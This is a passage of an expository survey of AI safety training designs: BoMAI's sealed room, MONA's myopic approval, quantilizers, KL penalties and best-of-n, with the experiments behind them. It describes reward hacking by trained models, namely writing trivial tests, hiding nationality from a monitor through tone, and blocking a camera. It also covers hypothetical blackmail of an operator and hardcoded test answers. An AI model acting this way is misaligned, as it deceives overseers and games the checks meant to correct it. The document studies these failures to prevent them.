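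This theorem assumes a strong form of realizability, in which the agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's actual way of choosing actions. The operator comes and goes between episodes, so the true environment includes everything that might influence a person outside the room. Cohen and colleagues say this assumption makes BoMAI "extremely intractable", since the agent has to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

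The safety theorem is about benign hypotheses, which are those whose predicted rewards for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Under the theorem, for any probability short of certainty, say 99.9%, the designer can set *β* small enough that, with at least that probability, the agent plans only with benign hypotheses from some episode onwards. The proof assumes the memory argument, that any non-benign hypothesis that predicts accurately enough must need more memory within an episode than the true one does. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the agent.

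The theorem doesn't specify the episode at which safety begins or a value of *β* for a real room. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues offer a plausible argument that isn't part of the proof. The mentor's episodes can teach the agent that an open door means no more reward. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. Making the penalty harsher by lowering *β* also has a drawback. The true hypothesis needs memory too, to model the room, so a lower *β* reduces its starting weight compared with simpler, false hypotheses. That weight is in the denominator of the paper's bound on how much the agent explores, so strengthening the safety guarantee loosens this bound and gives less assurance that the agent will soon stop needing its mentor.

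The theorems don't cover two further worries. BoMAI has an incentive to produce convincing answers, and these are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the fault later and try again. They suggest asking the agent, in a new episode, for the best argument that its earlier proposal will fail. They take more seriously the possibility of blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. They reply that the agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can make the threat empty by doing nothing. But the operator would have to recognise which later actions would carry out the threat, and the agent may have disguised them.

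### Ten agents from a leaderboard

The only empirical evidence for BoMAI concerns the memory assumption, and Cohen and colleagues drew it from existing results instead of running an experiment. In September 2019 they looked at the leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems for reinforcement learning. For each problem, they picked the agent with the smallest network among the neural-network agents that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state.

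This left ten problems. A swinging pendulum, described by 3 numbers, needed a layer 8 units wide. Two versions of a lunar lander, each described by 8 numbers, had widths of 64 and 128. A two-legged walker described by 24 numbers had a width of 400, and a harder version, also with 24 numbers, had a width of 1,600. Width tends to rise with the count of numbers describing the problem, though not steadily, since the smallest problem, a car on a hill described by 2 numbers, used 20 units, more than the pendulum.

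The comparison supports only the loose idea that larger environments need more memory. Programmers chose these widths to get good scores and had no reason to find the minimum. Several of the agents use methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn how good each action is without learning to predict the world, whereas the assumption is about predictive models. The problems are also unrelated to one another, while BoMAI's theorem needs a comparison between a model of the room and a model of the same room plus part of the world outside. Cohen and colleagues name that comparison as the next step and report that they found no existing data on it. They present the leaderboard figures mainly to show that researchers could test the assumption.

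A journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), repeats the theorems and the leaderboard comparison and adds two untested variants. In the first, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the second, the agent has no reward and tries to say things that make the operator better at predicting future events.

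Both versions of the paper call BoMAI "wildly intractable" and compare it with minimax, as Veness and colleagues did with AIXI. Pure minimax is impractical for chess or Go, but Cohen and colleagues argue that nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without it. They expect a design for unambitious agents to become relevant suddenly once someone can approximate general intelligence with a practical amount of computation. However, some of BoMAI's design would be hard to carry over. A system that must browse the web or send email during a task cannot work from inside the room, because its actions reach the outside world before the episode ends. A language model also has no obvious counterpart to the two scratch pads, so a developer would need another way to penalise the wrong hypotheses about reward.

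### Approval in place of the box

An agent can be myopic without a sealed room if its training ignores the later consequences of each action. But most useful work takes many steps, and such an agent has no incentive to prepare for later ones. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents to address this problem. An approval-directed agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly, rather than the one it expects to produce the best outcome. The overseer provides the foresight by approving of actions that look useful for later steps.

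Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) put a training method called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) into mathematical form and tested it. They describe Christiano's proposal as having a similar target. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared the same year at ICML, a large machine learning conference. It does not cite BoMAI. Both papers use the general idea of myopia, analyse it with causal influence diagrams, and thank Tom Everitt, who helped develop that kind of analysis, but neither gives any sign that MONA descends from BoMAI.

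### MONA's objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected total of present and later rewards:

*r*<sub>i</sub> + *r*<sub>i+1</sub> + *r*<sub>i+2</sub> + …

(Developers often give later rewards somewhat less weight.) MONA replaces everything after the first term with a single number that arrives at once:

*r*<sup>I</sup><sub>i</sub> + *r*<sup>A</sup><sub>i</sub>

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward for the step, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may consult experts, run a prediction market or ask another AI model, but must not wait to see how the action turns out and score it on that. To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues record complete episodes, cut them into single steps and apply a standard learning algorithm to each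 step as if it were a separate episode.

MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two of its steps to work together. It does nothing about single-step reward hacking, in which a single bad action scores well. They consider this a good tradeoff because people can judge one step more easily than a long plan, and because early steps in a plan can undermine the checks on later ones.

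Their Theorem 3.1 expresses this in terms of incentives. An agent has a control incentive on some part of the world if it could score higher by controlling that part directly. In a causal influence diagram, this is the case whenever a chain of arrows leads from the action, through that part, to something that counts towards the agent's score. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects later states and, through them, later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. MONA leaves later rewards out of the score, so by the theorem the agent has an incentive to control only the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

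The proof takes a few lines, and its conclusion depends mainly on whether the diagram is correct. If approval in fact depends on later outcomes, the diagram is wrong and the conclusion no longer follows. Even with the right diagram, the agent can gain by making a human rater think that an action is better than it is. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, not what a trained network will do. Farquhar and colleagues, whose appendix on this subject is headed "No Guarantees", say that a model might pursue a multi-step hack that its training never encouraged, or start one by accident because the first step happened to look good. They cite a 2020 critique by Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training partly because a model may learn to plan within its own reasoning.

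They also prove that if the approval for each action is the total reward an expert would collect afterwards, an agent trained with MONA earns at least as much as that expert in every situation. It may earn more, whereas pure imitation could at best match the expert. If the approval comes from an optimal policy, the trained agent is optimal too. But "optimal" here refers to the reward the designers wrote down, so if that reward can be hacked, approval based on the best policy for it would teach the hack.

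### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In two of them, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models at the time, on two-step tasks. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced what the model learned to do in the first.

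In the programming experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a small Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed Gemini model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they checked the solution. The score for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experiment used 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt described it as a "bad programmer" and asked for incorrect solutions, which left room for improvement through training.

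Suppose the judge gives thorough and trivial tests the same score of 0.9, and the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the reward is the fraction of tests passed plus a tenth of the judge's score, which comes to 0.69 for thorough tests and 1.09 for trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours trivial tests. MONA uses only the judge's score to reward the first step, so both kinds of test get 0.09 and the model has no incentive to choose trivial ones.

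After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was given a list-sorting problem. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's built-in sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the visible reward, while MONA did better on high-quality tests that Farquhar and colleagues had held out. MONA seems to have largely preserved the model's existing habits rather than taught it to test thoroughly, since nothing in the reward encouraged thorough testing. A model with worse habits might have kept those too.

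In the loan experiment, the model first summarised a fictional application for a $5,000 loan, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always correct. The applicant's income and expenses indicated the correct answer only 70% of the time. The designers wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a second Gemini model penalised any summary that referred to it. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost a point, so a model using only the finances could average at most 0.4.

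MONA ended up close to 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored above that limit, although its summaries hardly ever triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, its summary described a very low ratio of debt to income. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality to English, the summary included a warning that the same figures left very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities across the data greatly reduced the ordinary model's score and left the MONA model's unchanged. Each method had five runs.

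An accident during the project suggests that the monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality did not cause the model to hide it. In one experiment the team mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a hidden code between two steps and that MONA removed the incentive for it, but it provides little evidence about how models respond to being monitored.

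The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four gridworld that allows longer plans. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to deliver only one box, so a camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one of the two boxes, it can deliver both.

Here Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the best policy exactly for any planning horizon, from 1 step (MONA) up to the full 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When random noise made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but a range of horizons still gave good performance without hacking. In a separate test, they started with a neural network that always blocked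 the camera, and training it with MONA removed the habit. This is evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives rather than only keeping it from discovering the hack.

The one-step agent on the grid implements MONA exactly, because it chooses the action with the highest sum of reward and approval. The language models only approximate MONA, since training a network on an objective does not ensure that the network maximises it. The grid's overseer was also unusually good, because its approval came from a policy optimal for the designers' true goal, sometimes with added noise. A real overseer would have no such policy to consult.

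Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The team expected the agents to learn to collude under ordinary training but not under MONA. Agents trained in the ordinary way sometimes tried collusion, for instance by signalling their limits through the size of an opening bid, but they always went back to competing, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

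### Where hacking remains or returns

The requirement that approval must not depend on outcomes mattered in practice. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a fixed copy of a model, which made the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it could still influence the fixed copy. It learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the profitable answer, and nationality again determined the decisions.

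They therefore rank the ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. In the next, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, which allows plans that a person can understand but could not carry out. After that, the overseer relies on a stronger predictor or on simulations. In the least safe, the overseer watches the whole episode and passes its final reward back as approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Each step down the ranking lets the agent use more strategies that people would not have thought of, including harmful ones.

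Single-step hacks remain possible everywhere on this scale. In the programming experiment, a model could write code that recognised each expected test and returned the stored answer. A chatbot can tell users what they want to hear within a single reply. Developers can limit the damage by making steps small enough to judge reliably, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the safe size for a very capable system is uncertain.

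MONA may also reduce performance. The MONA paper gives the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go, this would only make the agent worse, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is only a proxy, nobody can be sure whether a baffling move is brilliant or just exploits a flaw in the reward.

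For this reason Farquhar and colleagues advised against using their own method for now: "we do not recommend that today's systems be trained with MONA". They reasoned that current agents were too weak, and the stakes too low, to justify the loss, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them. They also warned against combining a monitor's score with ordinary training over long horizons unless the developer accepts the risk of hidden reasoning. The advice dates from January 2025 and depends on how capable systems are.

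### Approval from a learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Heath examined what happens when approval comes from an imperfect model instead of a perfect calculation. The paper begins with the original contrast on the grid. Ordinary training ended with the agent hacking in 91.5% of episodes and doing what the designers wanted in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. These numbers come from data that Google DeepMind had released, so they confirm the original team's findings without adding a full new training run.

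The new part replaces perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belongs to a hack. Approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. As Heath notes, the agent had probably barely learned anything. It usually failed to deliver even one box, so it had little opportunity to deliver two, as the hack requires. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might have produced good behaviour or brought the hacking back.

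Another difficulty is that someone has to provide labelled examples of hacking to train the classifiers. MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when the overseer cannot recognise a hack, and a method that learns approval from labelled hacks loses that advantage. A better test would use an overseer who knows what useful work looks like but has never seen the camera trick.

### Use in laboratories

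No public document from a major laboratory in 2025 or 2026 appears to report that a production model was trained with MONA. This is weak evidence that none was, because laboratories publish little about how they train their models. Even in the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues withheld some details of their reinforcement learning procedure as proprietary. But their advice is a good reason to think that Google was not using the method when the paper came out.

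A weaker form of myopia was already common by then. When a company applies RLHF to single answers, the score for each answer does not depend on what happens later in the conversation. This is roughly the structure of MONA if the whole answer counts as one step. Developers adopted it before MONA existed and for other reasons, so it does not count here as a borrowed idea. It may also be temporary, since Farquhar and colleagues expect developers to train models over increasingly long sequences of steps, where the choice between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning matters.

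## Quantilizers and their relatives: KL penalties and best-of-n sampling

A myopic agent still looks for the highest-scoring action, so it can exploit any flaw in the score that it can reach in one step. A quantilizer limits how hard the agent searches by picking at random from the better options in a trusted source of actions, called the base distribution. Jessica Taylor introduced the design in a 2016 workshop paper. The base distribution might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, according to *New paper* (2015), the announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked.

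### A random pick from the top

Suppose a firm wants a program to trade shares, and a model of human traders supplies 10,000 equally likely trading plans. Only one plan would crash the market, and it has the highest expected profit. An agent that maximises expected profit always chooses it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 ranks the plans by expected profit, keeps the top 1% and picks one of those 100 at random. It crashes the market with probability 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the human traders.

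In general, let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution. The quantilizer keeps the highest-ranked actions until their probabilities add up to *q*, discards the rest, and divides by *q* so that the total is 1 again:

*Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q* if the agent keeps *a*, and 0 otherwise

An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If *c*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, the expected harm is also at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, and the bound holds however wrong the score is. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the base distribution might produce.

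In its announcement, MIRI also answers an old objection to agents that accept any good enough result, which is that such an agent might build a maximiser because maximisers reliably get good results. A quantilizer would rarely build one if the people whose actions make up its base distribution rarely would.

### Twenty choices in a row

The bound covers a single choice. Suppose the source is a trader who tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to buy or sell one share. Any particular run of 20 trades has a probability of about one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 that decides minute by minute always picks the more profitable of the two trades, so it produces one particular run with certainty. Each trade in that run is twice as likely as it was under the source, which makes the whole run 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, times as likely.

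This does not matter much if each trade does a small harm regardless of the others, because the expected total then at most doubles. But 20 purchases in a row might push a thinly traded share to a false price, and then the guarantee for the whole session is worthless. The agent can restore the factor of 2 by ranking complete 20-minute plans and choosing once from the top half. But it then has to evaluate whole plans, and it makes much less profit than an agent that picks the better trade every minute.

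MIRI mentions repeated games as a setting where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Another is a world where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. The average harm under the base distribution is already large there, so limiting expected harm to 1/*q* times that average offers little protection.

### Why the top slice is the best choice

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under a worst-case limit on harm. Suppose the designer knows only that harm is never negative, and requires expected harm to be at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's, whatever harm each action turns out to do. Because a single action might do all the harm, the agent must give each action *a* a probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. The agent maximizes its expected score under that limit by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as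 the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until the total is 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

The condition that harm is never negative allows the proxy to overestimate an action but not to underestimate it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) expresses true performance as the visible score plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the demonstrators' true performance by at most *k* points on average, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average visible score minus *k*/*q*.

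Suppose the hidden cost averages 0.2 points. If the top 10% of human plans average 70 points on the visible score, the guarantee is 70 − 2 = 68. If the top 1% average 80, it is 80 − 20 = 60, and if the top 0.1% average 85, it is 85 − 200 = −115. In this example, searching harder raises the visible score but quickly lowers the guarantee.

Carey proved that the case for quantilizing disappears when the proxy can badly underestimate an action's value, because the quantilizer may discard the actions with the most hidden value. If this hidden value has a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure imitation or pure maximisation gives the best guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

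### The grid with the faulty square

Two groups of experiments tested quantilizers directly. In the first, Everitt and colleagues used their 25-square grid, which has one faulty square. Their quantilizer starts from an even choice among squares, and its cut-off is a level of observed reward rather than a share *q*. They compared it with Q-learning and with softmax Q-learning, which favours actions of high estimated value but chooses partly at random. The table gives observed reward, then true reward, per step, averaged over 100 runs of a million steps each.

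| Agent | One good square | Two good squares | Four good squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, cut-off 0.2 | 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, cut-off 0.5 | 0.94 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, cut-off 0.8 | 0.98 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.77 |

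On average, the quantilizer earned more true reward than both alternatives in every case, and about the same observed reward as Q-learning. Individual runs varied widely because each settles permanently on one square, and a run that draws the faulty square earns almost nothing.

No square shows a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three cut-offs should admit the same squares. Drawing evenly from them would give a true reward of about 0.45 with one good square, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four good squares roughly match these figures, but the results of 0.13 and 0.05 with one good square are far below 0.45, which suggests that the code did not draw evenly in those runs.

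Softmax also chooses at random, but it did badly. Everitt and colleagues explain that if many actions lead to a faulty state, an agent that randomises over actions will keep ending up there. The quantilizer instead randomises over which state to go to. The same problem arises when an agent chooses among whole policies, because most of the high-scoring policies may get their reward from one faulty state. Their general agent therefore samples only among policies that collect reward in different states. This is the version they called unsuitable for practical use.

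### Three games with human demonstrations

Carey ran the second group of tests, on three simulated tasks with altered rewards:

| Task | Visible score | What the designer wants | Human demonstrations | Reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Reach the finish line quickly | 901 | SARSA |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | PPO |
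| Video Pinball | Score in the game | The same score, without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Rainbow |

The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy only the top-scoring share *q* of the demonstrations, with *q* as low as 0.01. Carey compared them with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximised the visible score.

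The maximisers all gamed the score. The car sat on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with *q* = 0.01. In that task, the demonstrations that leaned the most were also better ones. Quantilizers with larger *q* hardly improved on imitation in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but across all three tasks this is true only of the maximiser baseline.

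Video Pinball was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied, because the hidden part of its reward is a penalty, never positive. Yet quantilizers did only moderately well, with no clear trend as *q* changed. Carey points out that the agents had only a sample from the base distribution and learned only an approximation of the quantilized one. The sample was also small. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, which is very little data for training a deep network. The results are therefore better evidence about imitation learning from scarce data than about the theorem.

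### What language-model developers already do

A language model offers a much better supply of samples, and two common techniques resemble quantilization. One is best-of-*n* sampling, where the model writes *n* answers, a reward model scores them and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The other is the KL penalty in RLHF. KL divergence measures how far a new policy *P* departs from the base *D*:

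KL(*P* ‖ *D*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log(*P*(*a*)/*D*(*a*))

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Training maximises the expected reward minus *β* times this divergence, where the developer chooses *β*. A quantilizer makes every action it keeps 1/*q* times as likely, so its divergence is log(1/*q*).

| Method | KL divergence from the base | Largest rise in any action's probability |
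|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | log(1/*q*) | 1/*q* times |
| Best-of-*n* | log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* | *n* times |
| KL penalty | depends on *β* and the reward | no fixed limit |

Best-of-*n* keeps the quantilizer's safety bound. An answer can be selected only if the model generates it, and the chance of that in *n* attempts is at most *n* times the chance in one. If a disastrous answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, best-of-100 selects it with a probability of at most 1 in 100, the same bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. The quantilizer's optimality theorem does not apply to best-of-*n*, however. The answer best-of-100 selects ranks on average at the 99.0th percentile of the base model's answers, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer. Best-of-100 also has a lower KL divergence from the base model, at 3.6 nats compared with 4.6.

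A KL penalty does not preserve the quantilizer's bound. A policy 4.6 nats from the base, the same distance as the quantilizer, could cause the 1-in-10,000 disaster about 57% of the time if it otherwise behaved like the base. The KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use all of it to make one action more likely. Part of the guarantee remains, because an action with zero probability under the base also has zero probability under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it.

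Both techniques appear to have been invented independently of Taylor's paper, although best-of-*n* satisfies one of its two theorems. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) traces the KL penalty to work on sequence models from 2017 onwards and mentions quantilization only as a closely related approach. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the penalty's main purpose as keeping a model in the range where its reward model is accurate, which is close to Taylor's reasoning. Quantilization also seems easy to reinvent, as Carey notes that Mishra and colleagues arrived at it independently in 2017 while working on planning with learned models.

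Best-of-*n* compounds in the same way. The factor is *n* when it is applied once to a complete answer. If an agent picks the better of two candidate actions at each of 20 steps, the factor is again about a million.

### Sampling a quantilizer and training one

Some researchers still think nobody knows how to build a quantilizer. The wiki entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill published *Risk-Averse AIs* through the research organisation Forethought in June 2026, and when a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked about quantilizers, one of the two replied that training one is an open problem.

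The opposite view is that no further training is needed. A developer can take a language model that has only learned to predict human text, sample many answers, score them and return one at random from the top fraction *q*. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* presents this as the natural construction but argues that it is of little use. Each answer requires about 1/*q* samples but gains only log(1/*q*) in optimisation, so a million samples provide about 20 bits. The essay concludes that the computation would probably be better used to train a larger model for longer.

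The essay also argues that the safety gain is doubtful. A prompt might ask for the plan of a good and extremely capable person, but the model may write as someone who only believes they are good. With enough samples, it may write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a human expert. The smaller *q* is, the more weight such rare characters can get. A commenter on the essay replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the model they sample from, which matches what Taylor proved.

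The two camps are mostly talking about different systems. Sampling works for a short answer that a reward model can score. An agent that works for days would have to sample and score complete courses of action, or choose step by step and lose the bound. Training a second network to imitate the selected samples would remove the need for repeated sampling. But that network would only approximate a quantilizer, as Carey's did, and it could make some rare action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

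### When staying close is not enough

Developers have good evidence that optimising a learned reward too far makes models worse. The standard early study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used one reward function as the "real" goal and a simpler one as the proxy. As the optimised policy moved away from the base model in KL divergence, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola.

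The same happens in more recent experiments. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Google's small Gemma2-2B model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Although their training formula subtracts a KL penalty, after one pass through the data the model won only 0.37% of comparisons with its starting point, and its answers had more than doubled in length. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. So a KL penalty can help if it is strong enough, but nobody knows the required strength in advance.

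Kwa and colleagues showed that for some proxy rewards, no KL penalty is strong enough to prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the proxy. They treat the proxy as the true value plus an error, and as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proof, the outcome depends on the error's tail. If extreme errors are fairly common (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can reach any proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, with no gain in true value.

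For example, suppose errors larger than *t* occur with probability 1/*t*<sup>2</sup>. To raise the average proxy reward by 10, a policy can produce such an error with probability 10/*t*. This takes less than 0.1 nats of KL divergence at *t* = 1,000 and less than 0.0002 at *t* = 1,000,000, and the amount needed approaches zero as *t* grows. If the probability of an error above *t* is instead *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, which is light-tailed, the same gain takes about 10 nats however large *t* is.

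Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. They find a similar division between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when an agent accepts any action that scores above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with the true values, raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone, and the expected true value returns to the base distribution's average. The quantilizer's cost bound still holds in that case, but the agent is no more useful than the base distribution.

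To find out which case applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model looked light-tailed, while the scores of 30,000 random token strings were ambiguous for the larger reward model. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the reward by roughly 0.02 at a KL divergence of about 13 nats, so the theorem's low-KL hack was not available there. They warn that the errors are probably not independent of true value and that future reward models may have heavier tails. They think the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

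One suggested remedy is a bounded reward. Fu and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to keep the reward between 0 and 1, and the resulting model beat the one they started from in 71% of comparisons, after correction for length. But clipping the reward to a band around its running average did as badly as leaving it unbounded.

### A different measure of distance

Another remedy is to replace the KL divergence. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* when the agent follows a reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does. They measure distance from the reference policy by the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared ratio of new to old probabilities and subtracts 1. Because the ratio is squared, a policy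 that concentrates on a single rare action has a large divergence. In the trading example, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99, while the policy that has the same KL divergence but causes the disaster 57% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 3,300.

They also compare how often two policies visit each state, rather than which actions the policies choose there, because a small change in actions can lead to entirely different states. The training objective subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>). A policy provably improves the true reward if its gain on the proxy exceeds this strength times the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies.

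For a one-step choice, this rule also shows how small *q* can safely be. Suppose *r* is 0.9 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. Choosing from the top 10% raises the proxy by 1.75 standard deviations, and the penalty is 1.31, so the true reward must improve. Choosing from the top 1% raises the proxy by 2.67, but the penalty is 4.34, so the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward improves.

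*Correlated Proxies* reports that, in every environment tested, penalising divergence in the states visited gave more true reward than penalising divergence in actions. Results also depended less on the strength of the penalty with chi-squared than with KL. The implementation has to estimate the divergence with a second neural network, so the guarantee applies to it only as far as that estimate is accurate.

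### Doubt as a penalty

Best-of-*n* fails in the same way when *n* is large, and Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how badly. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from three sets, and a reward model chose among up to 512 answers. The first two sets contain mathematics problems and the third mixed reasoning tasks. Accuracy rose with the number of answers and then fell:

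| Selection by | GSM8K, best / at 512 | MATH-500, best / at 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The cost bound cannot prevent this. It limits the harm to 512 times the base model's, which is useful for a very rare disaster but not for wrong answers, which the base model often gives.

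Yu and colleagues' penalty measures how unusual an answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and subtract its prediction error from the score. They trained the network only on GSM8K problems, but it also improved results on the other two sets. On both, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, which means much of the improvement there came from relying less on the reward model. They prove that the method beats ordinary best-of-*n* in a simplified linear setting, but the proof doesn't cover language models.

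### The imitator and the people it imitates

These remedies all take the base distribution as given. Cohen and colleagues, including Hutter and Stuart Russell, ask what happens when the base is an imitator, a model that only predicts how trusted people would act. Training keeps the KL divergence of the people's behaviour from the imitator's predictions small, and the KL penalty does the same for the agent's behaviour. This does not keep the agent close to the people, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. If people never take an action and the imitator gives it a small probability, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the people.

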